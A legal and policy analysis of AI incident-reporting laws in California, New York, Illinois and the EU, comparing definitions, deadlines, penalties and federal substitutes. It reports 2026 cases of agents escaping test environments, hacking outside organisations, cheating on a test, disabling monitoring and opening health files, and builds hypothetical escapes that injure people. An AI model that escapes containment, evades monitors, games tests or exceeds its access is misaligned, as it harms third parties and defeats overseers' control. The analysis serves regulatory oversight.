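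An injury does not have to be serious to make a loss of control reportable. If an escaped agent disrupts a warehouse's machines and this causes a worker to break a wrist, the developer must report it. If the agent instead destroys $900 million worth of a bank's records and nobody is injured, the developer has no duty to report a loss of control. Neither law defines "loss of control". California's attorney general uses the term for agents that left their test environment, but a developer might argue that it never lost control of an agent it could have switched off at any time.

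Harm counts as catastrophic only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Damage to intangible property, which probably includes data, counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

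The laws refer to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", without specifying how much harm. The natural reading is that a risk of mass casualties materialises only when mass casualties occur. A user could release a pathogen made with a model's help and kill three people without anyone stealing the model's weights, the developer losing control of the model or the model deceiving the developer. On that reading, the developer would not have to report the deaths.

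A court could avoid this by holding that any harm counts if it comes from an event that could have killed more than 50 people. The California Legislature's instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally would support that, but the wording fits the narrower reading better. The 24-hour notice has a similar weakness, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident. A developer that learns of a planned release may not yet have a listed incident to report, although any sensible company would still call the police.

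### Deception without an injury

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. The model has to deceive the developer, not just a customer, in a way that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring. Breaking through a technical barrier without misleading anyone may not qualify.

The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it probably does not apply if a model deceives its monitors during a chemistry exam.

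Whether deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to decide, because the laws do not specify what to compare the risk with. If the baseline is the developer's latest risk assessment, which is the obvious choice, a company that had already rated the risk as high could argue that one more case of deception did not raise it much, while a company with an optimistic assessment would have to report the same behaviour.

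In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This comes close to this part of the definition, but the ability alone is not enough, because the definition covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques. If the agents switched off monitoring during ordinary work and hid it from staff, the only remaining question would be how much that raised the catastrophic risk.

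### Wider definitions in other texts

SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protections has a second definition of a critical safety incident. This definition also covers weight theft or tampering that leads only to property damage, and it is not limited to models above the computing threshold.

This wider definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, because the chapter covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not add to the duty to report incidents. An engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that could cost customers money but would not injure anyone may therefore be protected, even though the company would not have to report such a theft to the state.

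Under the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, an event could count as an incident even if it injured no one. Theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The final law keeps a test based on evidence of risk only for deception by a model.

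The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers more kinds of harm. An incident or malfunction counts if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, whether or not the developer lost control of the model, so the three deaths in the pathogen example would clearly count.

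Signatories of the EU code must report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of weights, within five days, but these breaches are not on the AI Act's own list. A provider that has not signed the code could therefore argue that it need not report a theft until the theft leads to one of the listed harms.

The next table compares the definitions for four events, assuming that each involves a frontier model which is also a systemic-risk model:

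| Event | SB 53 and final RAISE | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and do no further harm | No | No | Yes, if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Thieves use the weights to cause $10 million in property damage | No | Yes | Yes, if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Yes |
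| An agent hacks another company and nobody suffers an injury | Only if it also meets the test for deception | Only if it also meets the test for deception | Probably | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| A model deceives its developer's monitors and does no further harm | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably, if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Probably not |

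The state laws go further than the EU code on deception. Under the code, a signatory that catches a model deceiving its monitors probably does not have to file an incident report unless the deception leads to a serious breach or another listed harm. It may have to update its Model Report, though, because a near miss is one of the code's grounds for an update.

### Three starting rules

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours run from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the EU code, the count starts when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

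Suppose a developer has to follow all three rules. On Tuesday 1 June 2027 it loses control of an agent, which breaks into a warehouse company's computers and disrupts the machines there. One of the machines injures a worker. The developer learns what happened in stages:

- On Thursday 10 June, the warehouse company sends it evidence that its model carried out the attack.
- On Monday 14 June, the warehouse company tells it about the worker's injury and the machine that caused it.
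- On Monday 5 July, its own investigators confirm that the loss of control led to the injury.

| Rule | Count starts | Length | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 June | 5 days | 15 June |
| New York | 14 June | 72 hours | 17 June |
| California, if "discovering" means learning the facts | 14 June | 15 days | 29 June |
| California, if "discovering" means confirming the incident | 5 July | 15 days | 20 July |

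The rules' start dates differ by up to 25 days, and their deadlines by up to 35. If California cut its limit to 72 hours but let companies wait for confirmation before starting the count, the report would be due on 8 July, still three weeks after New York's.

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A court should probably hold that a company discovers an incident when it learns the essential facts, even if it is still checking them. A company could argue that it must first establish every part of the definition, including the cause of the injury, but that reading would let it delay the start of the count by investigating slowly. It would also fit poorly with the legislature's finding that public authorities need to hear promptly about emerging risks.

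New York's wording makes that argument unnecessary, because the test is whether the facts would support a reasonable belief, even if the company's managers didn't hold one. A developer might still claim that the word "or" lets it count from its formal determination, even if it learned the facts weeks earlier. That reading would make the words about reasonable belief almost redundant, because a company nearly always learns the facts before it makes a determination. The count should therefore run from whichever comes first.

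The definition of an incident affects both whether and when the count starts. Even in New York, the developer needs facts about the whole incident before the count starts. In the warehouse example, the company knew by 10 June that it had lost control of an agent that had attacked someone. New York's count did not start until four days later because the company did not yet know about the injury. The EU code's count started on 10 June because a serious cybersecurity breach qualifies as an incident even if nobody is injured.

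### An alert that nobody reads

The three rules depend on what the developer knows, but do not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A company would struggle to claim ignorance if its head of security had read the evidence. It is less clear whether a company would be considered to know about an event that only an automated monitor had flagged.

This came up in an incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that the company detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the incident had been reportable, two hours would have made little difference to a 72-hour deadline. But if the count starts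 only when a human knows, an alert left unread for three weeks could delay it by three weeks.

A developer that monitors its models badly may also discover incidents later and so gain more time to report them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

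Under New York's rule, a company has learned the facts if its staff read the signs and ignored them, but not if nobody read them. Legislators could close this gap by starting the count when a reasonably careful developer would have known. That would encourage better monitoring, but it would also make the deadline harder to calculate, because a court could decide months later that the company should have noticed sooner.

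The state laws require a large developer's safety framework to cover how it identifies incidents. A company that promised round-the-clock monitoring in its framework but did not provide it could therefore violate the law even if it reported an incident promptly after discovering it late.

### Three events from 2026

SB 53 and the EU rules were already in force when the three incidents below happened. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its 72-hour limit did not apply to any of them. As far as the public facts show, none clearly met the state laws' definition either. The dates in the table show when reports would have been due if the events had been reportable and each limit had applied:

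| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | 18 June | In August | 3 September at the latest | 5 September at the latest | 15 September at the latest |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | 2 August at the latest | 4 August at the latest | 14 August at the latest |

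On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face later found activity by the agents going back to 9 July, IBTimes UK reports, although they spent only about two and a half days inside its systems.

No deaths or injuries from the attack have come to light, which rules out the weight theft and loss of control categories. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, which is one of the types of conduct listed under catastrophic risk. But Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which is very unlikely to amount to $1 billion in damage.

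The best argument for reporting the attack is that the agents deceived OpenAI. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they left an environment meant to contain them, and that OpenAI said they were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. The test measured their skill at exploiting software flaws, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations arguably does not apply. California Attorney General Bonta says the attack involved hundreds of agents acting together, and that scale could be evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

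But cheating on a test is different from getting past a company's monitoring. An agent can escape through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone, especially if nobody is watching closely. California's conclusion that the attack fell below the threshold is therefore defensible, though the agents' detailed records might contain evidence of deception that would change it.

The attack fits the EU code better, as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI's report to the AI Office would then have been due by 25 July. However, the main model involved was an internal research model, and OpenAI could argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has not placed on the market. That argument would be much weaker if one of the other OpenAI models that took part was already on the EU market and counted as a systemic-risk model.

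OpenAI took much longer to find its own agents than to announce the incident, which it did one day after tracing it. That was sooner than any of these limits. A press statement would not have replaced a report to the Office of Emergency Services or the AI Office, but the company could clearly have met a 72-hour deadline with a short report.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. Bonta's complaint lists databases of sensitive health information held by foreign governments among the targets of OpenAI's agents.

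Opening confidential files can harm the people they describe, but it is not a bodily injury, and there is no known sign of catastrophic damage. California would require a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The access might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. The EU's category for breaches of fundamental rights fits less well, because it refers to obligations under EU law and the files belonged to an Australian public body.

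If these rules had governed OpenAI's 10 September notice to Australia, the notice would have missed both the 72-hour and five-day limits. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

These limits would have mattered little compared with the 44 to 74 days OpenAI took to notice the access. If California's 15 days ran from the incident itself, as in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, a report would have been due on 3 July, when OpenAI did not yet know about the access and so could not have reported it. Counting from discovery avoids this problem but allows a very late report when a company is slow to notice an incident.

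On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that had been running since April. A mistake in the tests' setup had let the models reach real systems.

Again, there is no public evidence of an injury or of damage near $1 billion. The argument for deception is weaker than in the Hugging Face case, since a model that attacks a real target because its testers accidentally gave it access has not necessarily misled them. The EU code could still apply if a breach was serious and the model was one the Act covers.

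The public disclosure gives only the latest date on which Anthropic could have learned of the breaches. If it found them all during a review at the end of July, a 15-day deadline would have ended in mid-August. If an employee had recognised one of them on 30 April, the deadline for that breach would have been 15 May, eleven weeks before the public heard about it. Outsiders need the date of discovery to judge whether a report was late, but none of the state laws requires a company to include it, and the only date companies have to give on the form is the date of the incident.

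### Whether regulators received reports

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported these events to California's Office of Emergency Services or to the EU AI Office. California considers the Hugging Face attack to have fallen below the threshold, so OpenAI had no duty to report it there, but it could have done so voluntarily.

This is difficult to check because the reports are secret. CalMatters (2025) points out that even the copies the state shares with legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

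During an investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 of these incidents when the state sued. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it had engaged constructively with his office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

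These figures show how much can happen at one company without creating a clear duty to tell the state. They do not show that OpenAI failed to file reports SB 53 required, because the incidents may all have fallen outside the law's definition and any reports would have gone to a different office.

Victims and other members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California. Hugging Face could have written to the Office of Emergency Services on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack. But the incident must meet the same definition, and the office does not have to review public reports.

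### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition keeps reports few enough for officials to read and act on. It also makes the duty easier to follow, because a company can usually tell whether someone was injured, while experts may disagree for weeks about whether an event raised the risk of catastrophe.

Developers also try to make their models misbehave in order to find problems. If every failed safeguard counted as an incident, a regulator could receive hundreds of reports about behaviour that testers had set out to provoke. A company that looked hard for problems would file more reports than a careless competitor and might appear more dangerous. Some companies might respond by testing less thoroughly.

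Judging by OpenAI's figures, a regulator could probably still manage the number of reports if the definition covered only real losses of control. Even if all 80 or so incidents had happened in one year, the company would have filed a report every four or five days. IBTimes UK notes that the incidents were not all successful attacks, so officials could probably deal with many of the reports quickly. The regulator would still need staff who can tell a trivial escape from a dangerous one.

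Ziosi and colleagues count this sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

### The case for including near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Whether an escaped agent injures anyone can depend on luck, such as which computers it reaches. The same weakness in a test environment could let one agent into a store of datasets and another into a hospital's systems. SB 53 would probably require a report only in the hospital case, and only after a patient was injured.

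Reports of near misses also give officials evidence while there is still time to prevent a disaster. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and shared the lessons without names. An AI company has more reason than an airline pilot to fear that competitors will learn trade secrets from a report, but the state AI laws already partly address this by keeping incident reports confidential.

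After the Hugging Face attack, several people closely involved with these laws treated a near miss as important. KTVU reports that the people who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly called the events a "warning shot". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

Legislators could include the most important near misses without requiring a report on every odd result. They could cover any case in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. This rule would have covered all three 2026 events, and a company could apply it without first estimating catastrophic risk. Legislators could also ask companies to include less urgent near misses in the three-month summaries. At present, a company has to report a near miss there only if it has included it in an assessment of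 catastrophic risk from internal use.

California may move in this direction. The expert panel that advised the governor in November 2026 recommended that the state expand incident reporting and shorten the 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Under a 48-hour limit, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 22 July, but only if the state had also widened the definition of an incident to cover it.

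## One incident, several regulators: overlap, penalties and federal substitutes

A single incident can require a developer to report to all three states and the EU. Suppose a large frontier developer in California has signed the EU code and sells the same frontier model in Europe and across the United States. An agent running on the model escapes the developer's control, breaks into the computers of a hospital in Lyon and changes the settings on a drug pump, injuring a patient. At 10 a.m. on Monday 4 October 2027, the hospital sends the developer convincing evidence of what happened. The agent is still in the hospital's network and could kill someone.

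The developer has a critical safety incident under all three states' laws because its loss of control of a frontier model caused an injury. The state definitions do not specify where the injury must happen, so an injury to a patient in France counts. Under the EU code, the attack is a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Report | Recipient | Due | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notice, all three states | An authority suited to the danger | Tuesday 5 October, 10 a.m. | The incident, with no list of details |
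| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 7 October, 10 a.m. | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Thursday 7 October, 10 a.m. | As in New York |
| EU code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Saturday 9 October | Harm and victims, chain of events, the model and evidence of its role, the company's response |
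| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 19 October | As in New York |

If the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the EU report would be due on Wednesday 6 October, before the New York and Illinois reports. A company that plans around a 72-hour deadline could therefore file its EU report late.

One urgent notice could satisfy all three states, because none of their laws requires the authority that receives it to be in that state. The French police would be an obvious choice here.

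### Why a developer would work to the shortest deadline

California allows 12 more days than New York and Illinois, but the developer would gain little by using them, because by Thursday it will already have written a report with the information California requires. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets New York's office share incident reports with other government bodies, so California officials could read New York's copy before the developer sends them one.

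The New York report would also make it harder to dispute when California's reporting period started. A company that told New York on 7 October that the event met the same legal definition could hardly claim in a California court that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended on 25 October.

The developer can file the short report in all three states on Thursday and amend it later. This gives California the same information as using the extra days to prepare a fuller account, with less legal risk.

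The 72-hour limit also affects how a company staffs its safety and legal teams. If the hospital had written at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due at 6 p.m. on Monday. The company therefore needs someone available over the weekend to decide whether an event meets the definition.

### What the overlap costs

In the example, the developer has to contact at least six authorities in 15 days. Once it has written one state report, the other two should take little extra work, because the three states share what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a "core regulatory template". The EU report takes more effort because it requires more detail and regular updates.

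The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents tech companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, including 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025. It is therefore of little use for estimating the cost of sending similar incident reports to three states.

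CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about definitions. He warns that states could define AI products differently and leave developers uncertain (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States have not yet done this for incidents. But if California widened its definition to cover near misses, as some of its advisers want, a developer might have to judge the same event under two tests within three days. His concern about small businesses is less relevant here because few of them train models with more than 10^26 operations.

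Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, which is a reason for more than one government to receive them. In the hospital example, this supports the EU's claim to a report better than any state's. California at least has a connection through the developer, which is based there. Illinois has no closer connection to the attack than any other state where the model is on sale, and a copy of the report from a federal agency might serve it just as well.

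### Penalties for a missed deadline

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can face it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | Attorney general, in court |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | Attorney general, in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | Attorney general, in court |
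| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model | European Commission |

The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms the Illinois figures for the signed Act.

If the developer in the example committed one violation in each of the three states by missing the ordinary report, and had no earlier violations, it would face at most $3 million in penalties. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 80 minutes. With earlier violations in New York and Illinois, the maximum would be $7 million, or about three hours' revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

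The EU's two limits, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €50 million could in theory face a fine of 30% of its turnover. The Commission would have to consider proportionality, and it can fine a provider only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

To fine a provider that missed one of the code's time limits, the Commission would have to show that the provider broke the Act itself, in this case by reporting with undue delay. It must also take the provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of the fine.

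Under the state laws, the penalty for reporting an incident late or not at all depends on the severity of the violation, but the maximum does not rise with each day of delay. A court could still treat a long or deliberate failure to report as more severe. New York and Illinois do impose daily penalties for a missing disclosure statement.

It is also unclear how many violations one incident can produce. The penalty sections refer to failing "to report an incident", which could mean one violation however many reports the company missed. But the urgent notice and the ordinary report have different deadlines and recipients, so a court could reasonably count two violations. California's maximum penalty would then be $2 million, and New York's could be $4 million if the second failure counted as a later violation.

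### Developers that must report but face no penalty

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. If the developer in the example had revenue of $400 million in 2026, it would have to file the same reports by the same dates, but none of the three attorneys general could seek the civil penalty if it missed a deadline.

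The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a sensible reason to spare them the cost of a safety framework, but a weaker one for excusing them from reporting an injury, since an incident report takes four short answers. Revenue is also a poor measure of how advanced a developer is. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing can train a frontier model and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold.

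The attorney general might instead be able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact. A developer would reply that the legislature chose to penalise only large companies, and a court would have to decide whether that choice rules out a penalty under a different law.

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their deadlines until 2027. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the state considers the Hugging Face attack to have fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the case is unlikely to settle the penalty for a missed incident report.

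### Replacing a state report with a federal one

All three state laws allow a federal rule to replace the state incident report. The state first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and complying with that rule counts as complying with the state's.

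A developer that makes this choice and then misses the federal deadline has violated state law. The state attorney general could therefore seek a penalty from a large developer even if the federal rule carried no penalty. Because a state can designate guidance, a federal standard that is voluntary for everyone else could become binding on a developer that opts to follow it.

The clauses differ in what the state gives up:

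| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional | Optional | Required |
| What the federal rule can replace | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The whole Act |
| Copy of the report to the state | Not required | Required at the same time as the federal report | Not required |
| Further condition | None | None | The federal rule must also require independent audits |

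The Illinois column follows the text the state Senate passed, as published by the Illinois General Assembly. Under that text, the agency must designate at least one federal rule, but it cannot do so until a rule exists that meets all the conditions.

Under California's clause, a developer could report only to the federal government, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would depend on federal officials to forward the report. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy.

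If Congress adopted California's definition of an incident, its 24-hour notice and its 15-day limit, the federal rule would match SB 53, so California could designate it. New York would probably have to refuse, because 15 days is five times its own limit. A developer could argue that New York should compare the two sets of rules as a whole, and that the federal rule's wider definition makes up for its slower deadline. But for every incident that New York already covers, the office could receive the report up to 12 days later than it does now, which is hard to call substantially equivalent.

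Even a 72-hour federal rule might not qualify as a substitute in New York if its clock started only when the company confirmed the incident. New York's deadline can run from reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which can come weeks before confirmation.

A state can also lose its federal substitute by later tightening its own rules. If California designated a federal rule with a 15-day deadline and then cut its own deadline to 48 hours, as the governor's expert panel recommended, the federal rule would no longer be equivalent, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to revoke the designation.

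### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress has not yet passed a reporting rule that the states could designate. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill with the seven-day limit, has been before the House since 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

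The bill's seven-day deadline is short enough for California's present law but more than twice as long as New York's limit. Nobody can tell whether the bill would be equivalent in other respects until the department sets the thresholds. If the thresholds left out some of the injuries that SB 53 covers, California might have to reject the federal rule despite its shorter deadline. For Illinois, the federal rule would also have to require audits.

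Other proposals would pre-empt state laws, meaning they would override them whether or not the states agreed. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

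An executive order does not repeal a state's laws, but it can put pressure on the state, and such pressure can work. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in an article quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with a 15-day incident deadline passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

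In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption made it worse than no bill.

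The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require developers to report incidents, and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in incident reporting, auditing and risk transparency. The word "new" is ambiguous on its own. The ban could exempt duties that states had already adopted, or it could cover any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. If it covered existing duties, the 15-day and 72-hour limits would both disappear.

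The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary act on incident reports. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The state offices that receive incident reports have no such power under the three laws.

On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

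A federal minimum would affect the three states differently. If the federal limit were seven days, New York and Illinois could probably keep their 72-hour deadlines, and developers would still have to file there. California's 15-day rule would be weaker than the federal one, which might replace it entirely. That possibility would give California's legislators a reason to shorten the deadline.

The comparison gets harder if a state's deadline is shorter but its definition is narrower. Suppose the federal rule covered near misses and allowed seven days. It would cover more events than New York's law but give companies longer to report injuries. Congress would have to specify whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions. Otherwise, companies and states would probably argue about it in court.

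### What the public learns

The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through records requests in any of the three states. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports it receives. None of these rules stops the victim from speaking, so the hospital in Lyon in the example could announce the attack on the day it wrote to the developer.

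Each state must instead produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's reports begin on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028, while Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first. California and New York could therefore include the hospital attack in their reports 89 days after the developer learned of it, if their offices had reviewed it by then, but Illinois could take another year.

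It will be difficult to keep developers anonymous because there are so few of them. If California reviewed only one incident in a year and described it as an attack on a hospital, most readers would know which company was involved. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it may publish little more than the number of incidents.

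*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES web page that links to the state's reporting portal, does not give the number of reports received. California's first yearly report could provide the first public count. A count of zero would not show whether developers had no incidents, failed to report them, or had dozens of escapes that fell outside the definition because nobody was injured.

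## What the deadlines show about where legislators expect risk

Reporting deadlines could also be evidence of when legislators expect AI models to become dangerous. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legislators demand information where they expect danger.
2. They demand it fastest where they expect the danger to be most urgent.
3. The deadlines therefore show where legislators expect danger and how urgent they think it is.

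The table below sorts the main deadlines by stage:

| Stage | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of it becoming known that it will | Nothing about a particular model | Nothing about a particular model, but a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file |
| Internal use | No regular summary | Summary of risk assessments every three months | As in California |
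| Release | Under the code, Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Transparency report by release | As in California |
| After release | Under the code, Model Report updates within five business days of confirming them, and at least every six months for the most capable models | New transparency report by the release of a substantially modified version | As in California |
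| Any stage, after an incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then every four weeks, with a final report 60 days after resolution | 15 days, plus a 24-hour notice if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, plus the same 24-hour notice |
| Any stage, for the safety framework | Not compared here | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | As in California, plus a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |

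Legislators' own statements give little support to the argument that reporting deadlines show where they expect risk. If the argument is right, EU legislators expect danger as soon as a model becomes powerful enough, which can be months before any customer uses it. State legislators would expect it mainly at release and after an incident, and would worry less about internal use. Legislators in New York and Illinois would also consider incidents more urgent than Californian legislators do.

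### What legislators said about where danger appears

The findings at the start of SB 53 suggest that the California Legislature was concerned about risk both before and after a model's release. In one finding, it said that incident reporting helps to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. In another, it said that prompt reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. Capabilities develop during training, and a company may discover them long before release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

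The phrase about post-deployment impacts comes from one of the eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The California legislature copied the first half of that principle almost word for word into a finding, which the New York State Senate then repeated with small changes. The phrase's appearance in both state laws is therefore weak evidence that two legislatures separately concluded that danger comes after release.

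The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the clearest statement about timing in a September 2025 analysis. It wrote that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment" when explaining why SB 53 should require summaries of risks from internal use. The committee noted that transparency reports cover only released models, and it quoted the California Report's view that oversight matters for internal testing as well as for what a model produces for outsiders.

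The committee thought the most serious risks might appear before release, but the duty that covers this period allows three months between reports. This weakens the argument that the deadlines show where legislators expect risk. Legislators had the committee's analysis when they considered the bill, though it does not prove that all of them agreed.

The EU's legislators also expected risk at every stage. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act's preamble, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and increase with its capabilities and reach. A model gains capabilities mainly in training and reach mainly through release. *Recital 114* calls for continuous risk assessment and for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market. *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model.

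None of these passages singles out training as the most dangerous stage. The recital on the two-week notice gives a practical reason for asking early: companies allocate computing power before they start training. The deadline therefore reflects when a company can notify the regulator about a model, but not necessarily when legislators expect the model to become dangerous.

### Asking for information because it is missing

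Legislators may also demand information because they don't know where the danger is. According to Bommasani and colleagues, one benefit of incident reporting is that regulators can define incidents by their harmful results and so discover new sources of risk without having to predict them all.

Ziosi and colleagues explain SB 53 in a similar way. Policymakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. On this view, a reporting duty is more a way to learn about risks than a prediction of where they will arise.

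The California Report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed publicly. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards against those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. A legislature that wanted only to fill the largest of these gaps would ask about events after release, even if it expected more danger before release.

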